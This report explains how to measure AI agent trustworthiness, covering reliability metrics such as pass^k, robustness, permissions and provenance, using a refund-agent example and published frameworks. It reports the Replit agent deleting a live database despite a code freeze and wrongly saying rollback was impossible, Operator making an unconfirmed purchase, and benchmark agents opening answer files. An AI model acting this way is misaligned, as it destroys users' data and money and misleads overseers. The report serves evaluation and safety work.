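# Measurable properties that make AI agents trustworthy: reliability, robustness, permissions and provenance

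## What it means for an AI agent to be trustworthy

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change things outside the model. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can edit a file, send a message or pay a bill itself. Companies now use agents for programming, research and customer support. Anyone who uses an agent needs evidence of how it behaves, what it can do and what record it leaves, as well as how good its answers are.

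### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use, whereas older software follows a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is complete or it needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent handles receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again. Nobody programmed that step in advance, and the freedom to take it makes an agent both useful and hard to predict.

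Four parts together produce this behaviour. The model is the trained network that reads text and produces the next step. The harness, which some papers call a "scaffold", is the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. The tools are the services the model can call, such as email or a payment system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, accounts and websites it can reach.

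In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The model is a general-purpose language model that the shop rents from a developer. The harness gives the model the shop's refund policy and each customer's message. The agent has three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The environment contains the shop's order database, payment account and mailbox. The agent has authority to refund up to $100 per order and must email any larger request to a member of staff. Before launch, the shop tests the agent on 50 tasks. Each task is a customer's request with a known correct outcome: a refund within the limit, a refusal or a handover to staff.

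Fifty tasks is a realistic size for a first test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent have large effects that show up in small samples. A mature agent may need more tasks and harder ones.

A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. The trace is the ordered record of the run's inputs, tool calls, results and outputs. A tester needs to distinguish the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end by saying the flight is booked, while the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For the refund agent, the tester therefore checks the payment account for the refund rather than relying on the email to the customer.

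### Why a result belongs to a configuration

Changing any of the four parts can change what the agent does or how much damage its mistakes do. If the shop keeps the same model but raises the refund limit to $1,000, the worst single refund becomes ten times as expensive. If it lets the agent read incoming mail from strangers, an attacker can put text in front of the model. Anthropic makes the general point that a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undo the work that went into a well-trained model.

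Test scores also depend on the configuration. In *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, the software vendor Arize describes a comparison in which a newer model appeared to beat an older one. The newer model tended to add a clause to its database queries that limits the number of rows returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. The scores reflected a real difference between the two configurations, but it would have been wrong to interpret it as a difference in the models' ability.

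The same caution applies to published results. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They used a single harness for each benchmark and warn that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results. A shop that puts the best-scoring model from such a study into its own harness has reason to expect good behaviour, but it has not yet measured its own agent.

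Software engineers have long had a notation for this dependence. In formal verification, where the aim is a mathematical proof about a program, the statement *M ⊨ P* means that the system *M* satisfies the property *P*. For systems that interact with their surroundings, engineers often write *E, M ⊨ P*: the system *M* satisfies *P* in the environment *E*. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, explains that writing *E* down makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. Her example is a self-driving car, whose safety a verifier would have to prove in the context of roads, traffic and pedestrians. Tests of agents yield frequencies where verification yields proofs, but the form of the statement carries over. A usable result reads: this model, in this harness, with these tools and in this environment, met this requirement in so many runs out of so many. (A decision to deploy needs a fuller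 description still.)

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of a person, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted, though people treat the two as the same in ordinary speech. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) takes this distinction from philosophy and applies it to the assessment of AI systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes trust, to a first approximation, as an attitude towards someone or something that involves some vulnerability, because whoever trusts stands to lose if the trust proves misplaced.

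*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents that write code. It defines trust as a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties that justify that reliance. People rely on systems that don't merit it, and they leave good systems unused when they cannot see how those systems work. The shop's manager may trust the agent completely after watching twenty refunds go through correctly. But none of those twenty customers asked for more than $100, so the manager would trust the agent just as much if the payment tool had no limit.

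According to research on automation summarised in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the manager trusts the agent because its emails are polite, the trust is unwarranted even if the agent is dependable, because a polite but careless agent would have won the same trust. Researchers typically test for warranted trust by making a system more or less trustworthy and measuring whether its users rely on it more or less. Before launch, a shop needs tests that measure the agent itself rather than its users' reliance on it, so that the manager has evidence on which to base trust. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, which discusses personal assistants and the integrity of the data they use, the security specialist Schneier (2025) says the usual mistake is trusting systems that nobody has made trustworthy.

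### What an average success rate leaves out

The most common measure of an agent is its average success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Rabanser and colleagues object that this rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, or a harmless formatting error from the deletion of a file. For example, two versions of the refund agent might both complete 45 of the 50 tasks, a success rate of 90%. The first fails on the same five every time, all of them orders paid partly by gift card, so the shop can send those orders to its staff and let the agent handle the rest unattended. The second isn't fit to run unattended, because it fails on a different five each time, sometimes by paying the wrong customer.

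Two incidents from 2025 show what this means in practice. The first involved Replit, a company whose agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying the service when the agent deleted his live production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrote that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

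Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's explanation that it "panicked". That is weak evidence, because a model generated the explanation in answer to a question, and the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback. SaaStr's account of the set-up explains more. Development work and live data shared one database, the agent had direct access to it, and Replit's platform could not enforce a freeze, so the order to stop was only a written instruction to the agent.

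Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from production ones. Replit's current documentation says the agent cannot modify the production database directly and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database are applied to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

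The other incident, which cost far less, involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before any step with real effects, such as a purchase. The written instructions in the harness repeated the rule, as the copy in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) shows. In February, Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In a column that the NZ Herald reprinted, Fowler describes logging the agent in to grocery services that held his saved credit cards, walking away from the computer, and getting an alert from his card a few minutes later. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, more than twice the lowest price it had found, although the cheaper shop had a minimum order. With fees and a tip, the bill came to $31.43, according to the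 AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report from the month before, had already shown that this could happen. Across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it, so it missed about one in twelve. On 100 typical requests, with the safeguards switched off, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A score of 87 out of 100 would hide how much those errors differed in severity. A user could reverse eight of them within minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a misdated reminder to take medication.

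The two companies fixed different things. In May 2025, OpenAI put a new model into Operator, and the confirmation rate rose to 94% overall and to 100% for the financial transactions in the test set (OpenAI, 2025). This improved the agent's behaviour, but it could still make a purchase without confirmation wherever it had a logged-in account and a saved card. Replit removed its agent's ability to write to the live database, so the safety of the data depended much less on whether the model obeyed a freeze.

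We can't tell from either incident how often such failures happen, since nobody has published the number of sessions that went well. The incidents also don't prove that an agent must be perfect to be useful. Fowler's agent was a useful assistant until he left the room. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

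### Four properties

Most of what went wrong in these cases falls under four properties. Reliability is how consistently an agent does the same task acceptably under its intended conditions. Robustness is how well its behaviour holds up when inputs, tools or surroundings change, by accident or by attack. Permissions are the limits on what the agent can do, which software outside the model enforces. Provenance is the record of who asked for an action or output, what they authorised, which system acted and on what information. Usage varies, and Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to also cover robustness to accidental changes, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures.

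Reliability and robustness are properties of an agent's behaviour, so developers can't install them directly or determine them from a design document. A tester has to estimate them by running the agent many times and counting the outcomes, which leaves some uncertainty. OpenAI's 92% is an estimate of this kind.

Engineers build permissions and provenance into the system around the model and then test them. The shop's payment tool, for example, might reject every refund above $100, whatever the model outputs. To test that limit, the tester looks for a way past it, such as two refunds of $60 on one order or a second route to the payment account. One success shows that the limit does not hold. To test provenance, the tester picks a past refund and tries to establish from the records alone who requested it and which policy the agent applied. Fowler attempted something similar after the egg purchase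 and could reconstruct only part of what had happened.

Strength in one property only partly makes up for weakness in another. The $100 limit caps the loss on each order, but an unreliable agent could still pay $100 on each of a hundred orders that deserved no refund, and the shop would lose $10,000 without the agent exceeding its permissions. Perfect records would show where the money went but would not recover it. Aleti and colleagues argue that trustworthiness comes from a combination of properties that together justify reliance in a given setting, and published lists name many more than four, including privacy and fairness. Which property should come first depends on the scenario and the configuration, according to *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026). If a member of the shop's staff approves every refund, an occasional wrong proposal takes a minute of that person's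 time. If the agent works alone overnight, the same error rate costs the shop money, and the limit on the payment tool is the only safeguard.

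## Choosing which properties to measure

MLCommons (2025), an industry association that builds shared tests for AI systems, asked its members what evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that can place an order or issue a refund. Thirty-four organisations attended a summit on the subject, and several groups have since published lists of properties that such evaluations could measure. The lists overlap, but the groups wrote them for different uses, and the same word can mean different things in different lists.

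### Lists from before agents

Engineers listed such properties long before AI agents existed. In 2004 Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr published a taxonomy of dependable computing. They defined dependability as service that people can justifiably trust, and listed its attributes as reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Rabanser and colleagues explain that reliability in this tradition is the probability that a system does its job without failing over a stated period and in stated conditions.

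The definition suits a pump better than an agent. It requires a clear idea of what counts as a failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have none of the three. For example, it is unclear whether the refund agent has failed if it pays the right amount but skips the identity check. Customers can also write anything to it, and the software around it keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their own measures as a working substitute until researchers can formalise the three requirements for agents.

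The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, reuses much of the older vocabulary. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, some of them compound, such as "secure and resilient". They include reliability, safety and security, as well as transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness.

Researchers have not agreed on a single list of properties to measure. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues reviewed 128 works for *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* and found taxonomies with as few as five characteristics and as many as 40 or more. The lists differ partly because different people need different evidence about the same machine. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants clean floors and a camera that doesn't leak pictures of the house, but largely ignores electrical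 safety, which a certification agency insists on. Máté and colleagues sort the characteristics into two groups: "ability", which covers whether a system dependably does what it is meant to do, and "assessability", which covers how far other people can check that it does. Reliability and robustness fall under ability, while provenance falls mostly under assessability, where the available metrics are less standardised.

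### Lists made for agents

To measure and compare models, Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and similar fields assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. US aviation regulators, for example, require flight-critical software to run deterministically. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions depart from normal. Aircraft sensors must pass tests at extreme temperatures, and a car-industry standard covers sensor limitations that cause failures even when every component works as designed. Predictability is whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Nuclear analysts, for example, model thousands of possible failures and estimate their probabilities. Safety is about how severe the failures are. Aviation aims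 for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

The Princeton group breaks these four dimensions into twelve metrics. It leaves out attacks, privacy, fairness and accountability. It also leaves out uptime and ease of repair, which depend more on the servers than on the agent's behaviour.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, also set out to measure, but they wanted a profile of the whole deployed system, including its prompts, tools and safeguards. Their five properties are:

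- reliability: the agent completes a legitimate request correctly;
- robustness: it keeps to its task despite attacks and faulty inputs;
- safety: it respects permission boundaries and seeks confirmation before risky steps;
- social-ethical alignment: it resists manipulation and discriminatory requests, and protects other people's information;
- operational integrity: it stays within its budget, recovers from tool failures and leaves a record that someone can audit.

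The researchers wrote 100 artificial scenarios, each testing one property, and scored each system by the share of scenarios it completed without a violation. The results make a good case for scoring properties separately. Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, passed all 26 reliability scenarios but only 3 of the 22 safety scenarios. In one safety scenario, a user says the legal department wants a confidential file sent to an outside auditor. An average over all 100 scenarios would have obscured the difference between the model's reliability and safety results.

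A list can also contain properties that its tests don't measure. Qi and colleagues include auditable records under operational integrity, but none of their nine classes of failure covers a missing or unusable record. An agent could therefore get full marks without leaving a record that can be audited.

For organisations that buy and deploy agents, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequence of levels for each task an agent might do. MLCommons intends the ladder to inform decisions about adoption and to direct testing to where it will be most informative. At R0, "research grade", existing academic benchmarks suggest that an agent may be able to do the task. R1, "capable", confirms that it can. R2, "bounded", means that it stays within its supported tasks. R3 has three parts that testers can examine in parallel: the agent protects confidential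 data, acts under the user's control and copes with unusual circumstances. R4 is "secure" and R5 is "reliable". The first version covers agents that serve the organisation deploying them, such as those that handle returns for a shop. In December 2025 no task had yet moved from R0 to R1, so the higher levels were still a plan.

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) is a guide to product design with five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with human values and expectations, protect privacy, and secure its interactions. Some of these translate directly into settings. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read files in its working directory by default but must ask before it changes anything. The framework includes no numerical measures for its principles, and it has no separate principle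 for doing the same task dependably. In a follow-up in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection (text planted in material the agent reads, meant to make it follow an attacker's instructions) or how reliably they reveal that they are unsure.

Records get the most attention in critical systems, where a failure can black out a city. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) make accountability and auditability one of their five dimensions in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, which covers power grids, vehicles and communication networks. They ask for logs that reveal tampering, versioned policies, traceable tool use and clear lines of responsibility.

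The table maps each list onto the four properties of the previous section.

| List and its use | Reliability | Robustness | Permissions | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework: managing AI risk | Validity, reliability | Resilience, security | Partly, under security | Accountability, transparency |
| Rabanser and colleagues: comparing models | Consistency, predictability | Robustness, without attacks | Compliance with rules, as behaviour | None |
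| Qi and colleagues: profiling deployed systems | Reliability | Robustness, with attacks; recovery from tool failures | Safety | Promised, with no failure class |
| McGregor and colleagues: choosing a product | Capable (R1); predictable behaviour (R5) | Robust (R3); secure (R4) | Bounded (R2); confidential and controlled (R3) | Explanations of actions only (R5) |
| Anthropic: designing products | None of its own | Secure interactions | Human control, privacy | Partly, under transparency |
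| Al-Refai and colleagues: critical infrastructure | Robustness and reliability, as one dimension | The same dimension; security | Safety and constraint satisfaction | Accountability and auditability |

Provenance has the weakest coverage. When it is covered, it often takes the form of explanations, which are a poor substitute for records. McGregor and colleagues would test whether an agent's stated reason for a high fare is true. This is useful, but even a true explanation doesn't establish who authorised the purchase.

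The permissions column also needs care, because most of its entries describe whether an agent obeys limits, not whether the software that enforces those limits works.

### The same word for different things

Lists of properties define "reliability" differently. Rabanser and colleagues use it for the whole subject and treat repeatability, which they call consistency, as one part of it. Qi and colleagues use it to mean completing a legitimate request correctly, so an agent fails if it refuses a harmless one. Their data contain 2,600 runs, one for each combination of 13 systems, 100 scenarios and two configurations. Because no combination was repeated, a perfect reliability score in that study doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again.

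"Reliable" is the top level of the ladder, and McGregor and colleagues describe it as a catch-all for whatever the earlier levels miss. It includes predictable behaviour, truthful explanations and loyalty to the declared interests of the deployer. In their example of loyalty, an airline's agent serves a customer who would pay for a premium ticket but would also accept basic economy. The agent passes if it books the premium ticket, though many customers would not call that reliable.

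"Safety" is just as ambiguous. In the Princeton set it means that failures have limited consequences, while Qi and colleagues use it to mean that the agent respects permission boundaries. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for $150, the agent tries to pay, and the payment tool blocks the payment because it exceeds the $100 limit. Qi and colleagues would count this as a failure, because they treat an attempted forbidden action as a violation even when software blocks it. On the Princeton measure, the agent has broken a rule, but probably with low severity, so its safety score would barely fall. Someone testing the payment tool would record a pass, because the tool enforced the limit. All three results are defensible, so a supplier's claim of "98% safety" is of little use to the shop unless the supplier explains which result it counted.

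### Why safety stays out of the average

A buyer with several agents to compare would like a single number. Rabanser and colleagues provide one, the plain average of three dimensions:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Safety has a separate score, which follows a classic formula for risk:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

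Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The Princeton group keeps this score out of the average because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them.

Averaging safety with other scores can hide serious violations. Suppose the refund agent scores 0.90 on each of the other three dimensions, and in one task out of 100 it commits a violation of the highest severity, such as sending one customer's details to another. Its safety score is 1 − (0.01 × 1), or 0.99. If the shop averaged all four scores, the overall result would rise from 0.90 to about 0.92, despite the serious breach. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere cannot offset any deterioration in it.

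This solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is also an average. An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks also scores 0.99, since 0.04 × 0.25 is again 0.01. A shop would do better to count high-severity violations and set a limit on that count. Averaging the other three scores can also hide a low one. An agent with perfect predictability and robustness but a consistency of 0.40 gets the same overall 0.80 as an agent that scores 0.80 on all three. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application, and to change the weights where equal weights make no sense.

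Qi and colleagues are stricter about combining properties into a single number. They call one system better than another only if it scores at least as well on all five properties and higher on at least one. Otherwise the choice is a trade-off, and whoever deploys the system has to decide which strengths matter more. They allow a weighted total once those priorities are known. Their approach seems the sounder default for a shop, which has to choose an agent for one job and has little use for a general ranking.

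### Would a capable enough agent make this unnecessary?

A sceptic could object that measuring these properties is a stopgap, and that developers should concentrate on capability because reliability will follow. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can predict its own results by always expressing complete confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument only for an agent with perfect accuracy. Imperfect agents with equal success rates can fail in quite different ways, like the two versions of the refund agent that both completed 45 of 50 tasks. An agent can also do well on a benchmark but much worse when the inputs change slightly. The Princeton group expects models to stay short of perfection on realistic tests, because researchers keep building harder ones. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public site with the group's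 results, larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. The site concludes that scale alone will not fix reliability, though this conclusion rests on the group's two benchmarks.

The point about harder benchmarks is the weak part of the reply, because a shop's refund requests don't get harder when researchers write harder benchmarks. If an agent succeeds on 99.9% of the shop's ordinary requests, measuring how its failures are distributed is worth much less than it was at 90%. For simple, stable tasks, the sceptic may well be right about consistency.

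The objection has less force against the other properties. A success rate measures performance under test conditions, which attackers do not keep to. It also usually measures outcomes, and an agent can reach a correct outcome by a forbidden route. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The task counts as a success because the caller was the real passenger, but someone who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. However capable the agent is, a shop that keeps no records cannot show a customer or a court why it refused a refund.

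### The order of the ladder

McGregor and colleagues would test later properties only after an agent has passed the earlier ones, to keep testing costs down. A mature testing system would have to cover thousands of tasks, and knowing that an agent keeps secrets well isn't useful if it can't do the job. In one of their fictional examples, four agents compete to manage stock for a small convenience store and only one proves capable, so the testers don't need to check whether the other three stay within bounds. The second level follows from similar reasoning, because a claim that an agent is robust or secure has no clear scope until someone has defined which tasks the agent supports.

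Security comes fifth in the sequence because an agent that leaks data or strays from its task in ordinary use is unlikely to withstand an attacker. Security tests can also reuse much of the material from earlier tests.

This is a sensible way for a consortium to spend its budget, but a risky way for a shop to plan a launch, because the refund agent will read messages from strangers on its first day. McGregor and colleagues intend the missing levels to warn buyers that an agent works in usual circumstances but has not yet been shown to resist attack. However, a sales department can advertise the "capable" label, and buyers may overlook the missing levels.

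Confidentiality and security are also hard to separate in practice. McGregor and colleagues illustrate confidentiality, which comes one level before security, with a user who asks an airline's agent for a seat on the same flight as an ex-girlfriend, without saying which flight. That user is already trying to extract private information. Testers who used only well-meaning requests to measure confidentiality would miss the people most likely to cause a leak.

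Some of the most valuable tests don't need a capable agent. An engineer can send the payment tool a request for $150 with no model connected and see whether the tool rejects it. The check takes minutes and protects the shop against later mistakes of that kind, so it makes sense to run it first. Predictable behaviour is a principle of the top level, but McGregor and colleagues already consider repeatability when they judge three of their tasks at R0, by looking at whether agents pass four consecutive runs.

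A fixed sequence also makes it easy to forget that earlier results may no longer hold after the system changes. If the shop adds a filter against malicious messages after its capability tests, it has to repeat the earlier tests, because the filter may also block genuine customers.

### What makes a property usable

A principle must meet four criteria to be included in the ladder. It must not prescribe how to build the agent, it must concern a risk of harm, it must be "testable, declarable, or measurable", and a higher score must always be desirable. The third criterion is rather lenient, since an unambiguous declaration by the company that deploys the agent is enough to satisfy it. The fourth is harder to meet than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues point out that consistency is desirable in an agent that writes production code but not in a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the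 same ideas every time.

To be usable as evidence, a property needs a defined quantity, a procedure that someone else can repeat, and a result that would count as failure. Published lists often don't define failure. The Princeton metrics, for instance, run from 0 to 1 but have no pass marks, because the acceptable level depends on the deployment. A shop that uses them has to set its own pass marks, preferably before it sees the scores.

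Compliance with a refund limit passes this test. The quantity is the number of orders on which the payment account shows more than $100 refunded without a staff member's approval, and a single such order counts as a failure. To measure this, the tester sends a written set of requests to a specified configuration and then reads the account. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an agent has broken a rule, which covers many kinds of rule but adds another possible source of error. For rules about money, the tester can avoid that error by checking the account directly.

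Value alignment does not qualify as a property to measure, because two careful testers could score the same run differently. Anthropic describes an agent that is asked to organise some files, then deletes apparent duplicates and rearranges all the folders. Whether this counts as misaligned depends on what the person wanted but didn't say. Anthropic says that reliable measures of value alignment are hard to build, partly because an evaluator has to deal with malign and benign causes at once. Until such measures exist, the company regards transparency and human control as particularly important. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* leaves ethical alignment out of its five properties for a different reason, which is that ethical alignment concerns an agent's conduct in general, while a decision to rely on an agent concerns a particular job.

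Values such as fairness and privacy still matter. Máté and colleagues distinguish reliability, which compares what a system does with what its makers intend, from fairness and privacy, which constrain what they ought to intend. Once somebody has written such a constraint into the specification, a tester can check it like any other requirement. Qi and colleagues do this in a scenario where the agent is supposed to refuse a user who asks it to filter people by whether they have children at school and claims that it did the same thing last week.

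The shop could write its own requirement that the agent make the same decision when two requests differ only in the customer's name. A tester can prepare 50 such pairs and count the mismatches. Before attributing the mismatches to the names, the tester has to know how often the agent changes its decision on identical requests.

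## Testing reliability by running the same task many times

A tester can measure how often an agent changes its decision by giving it the same request several times and counting the results. The tester can also use these runs to estimate the agent's average success rate, its chance of succeeding every time, and the uncertainty in both.

### From configuration to report

The tester first fixes the model version, instructions, tools, time limit and sampling settings to match those planned for the live system. Every run must then start from the same state. If the refund agent's test database is not reset after the first run, the second run starts with an order that has already been refunded, which is a different task with a different correct outcome.

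Faults in the harness can look like properties of the agent. When Princeton University audited the harness for one of its benchmarks, it found that missing software made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. The agent could also open a file that held the answers, and it often went straight to a website that published them. Repeating the task doesn't expose these faults, because they recur on every run.

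The test tasks should resemble the agent's real work, and each should have one correct outcome. Unclear wording makes an agent look less reliable than it is. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop jobs. They then rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program would check. The share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. With the vaguer instructions, an agent could make a different reasonable guess each time. Real customers are vague too, so the shop should keep some vagueness in its tasks. It should decide how the agent ought to respond, such as by asking a question, and grade that response.

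The agent then attempts each task several times, commonly five. Before grading, the tester separates failures of the test equipment from the agent's own. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) excludes a run if its records show signs of an infrastructure failure, such as exhausted credit, a crashed test environment or no tool calls. Excluding runs with no tool calls would work poorly for the refund agent, because the shop wants to count the times it rejects a request without looking up the order.

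The shop should count runs that hit the time limit as failures, because an unfinished refund is a failure to the customer. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave no score to runs that ended without an answer. When they allowed their small and medium models more time, more runs finished, but the average score of the finished runs fell, possibly because agents completed poor attempts that would otherwise have run out of time. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the extra time had made the agents worse. The shop should also write its exclusion rule before testing, repeat every excluded run, and publish the number of exclusions.

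*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, is the example to follow for grading. It compares the database at the end of each conversation with the state it should be in. The shop can check its payment account and mailbox the same way. The report then gives the number of tasks, the runs per task, the exclusions, and each score with its uncertainty.

### Why identical runs differ

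A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs.

In practice, repeated runs of the same task often produce different outputs. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change that order. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

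*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a programming agent at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One run searched a single file, made a change in the wrong place and failed the task. The other searched a whole directory, which led to a correct fix.

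Lowering the temperature made runs of the same task diverge later but didn't prevent them from diverging. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 with the default temperature and at token 56 with temperature zero. The lower setting also reduced the share of tasks solved from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the spread between runs stayed the same. A tester who switches to temperature zero to get more consistent results may therefore be measuring a worse agent. Some reasoning models also don't offer the setting.

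Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed the effect of batches by using software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on them. When they combined this with a temperature of zero, two of three small models became more reliable and the third became less reliable. All three still succeeded less often on three runs in a row than on one. Tools and timing can also differ between runs, so it is practical to measure the variation under the settings the agent will use.

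### One success, any success, every success

Suppose a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times. The tester summarises the results with three measures, computing each one per task and then averaging it over tasks.

- pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, estimated by *c* ÷ *n*.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, estimated by 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*).
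- pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, estimated by C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*).

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, there are ten ways to pick two of the runs, and both runs are successes in six of them, so pass^2 is 0.6.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that squaring the success rate, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, produces an estimate that is too high on average, because the same successful run can count twice. The gap grows with *k*, the number of runs in a row. If an agent has failed a task once in five attempts, raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives a 0.33 chance of five successes in a row, while the proper estimate is zero.

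Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 because they found agents inconsistent. Leading agents at the time completed fewer than half of their tasks, and on the retail tasks pass^8 was below 25%.

The shop runs the refund agent five times on each of its 50 tasks. The agent succeeds in all five runs on 40 tasks, four runs on 6 tasks, two runs on 2 tasks, and no runs on the last 2. That makes 228 successes in 250 runs, a pass@1 of 0.912.

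| *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| pass^k | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.848 | 0.824 | 0.800 |

The last column is easy to check by hand, since the agent succeeded at least once on 48 of the 50 tasks and every time on 40. Raising the overall average to the fifth power would wrongly give 0.63, because that calculation assumes every task has the same 91.2% chance of success, while here all the failures fall on ten tasks.

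pass@k is useful when something can check several attempts and keep a good one, as automated tests can for program code. The refund agent has one chance with each customer, and a wrong payment has already left the account by the time anyone could try again. Its pass@5 of 0.96 shows only that it is capable of completing at least 48 of the tasks. pass^5 is closer to what the shop needs to know: if five customers send the same request, how likely is the agent to treat all five correctly?

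Even five successes in five runs are weak evidence that an agent can do a task reliably. An agent that fails a task one time in five will still pass all five runs about a third of the time. Milletarì and Kundu warn that when every run succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of zero, but this doesn't mean the agent never fails the task. If a failure would be serious, the task needs far more runs. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the agent has to succeed 59 times in a row.

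### Consistency of outcomes, steps and costs

An agent that always fails a task is at least predictable on that task, and pass^k gives it no credit for this. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

averaged over tasks. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. For the refund agent, 42 tasks score 1, the 6 tasks with four successes score 0.36 each, and the 2 tasks with two successes score 0.04 each. The average is about 0.885.

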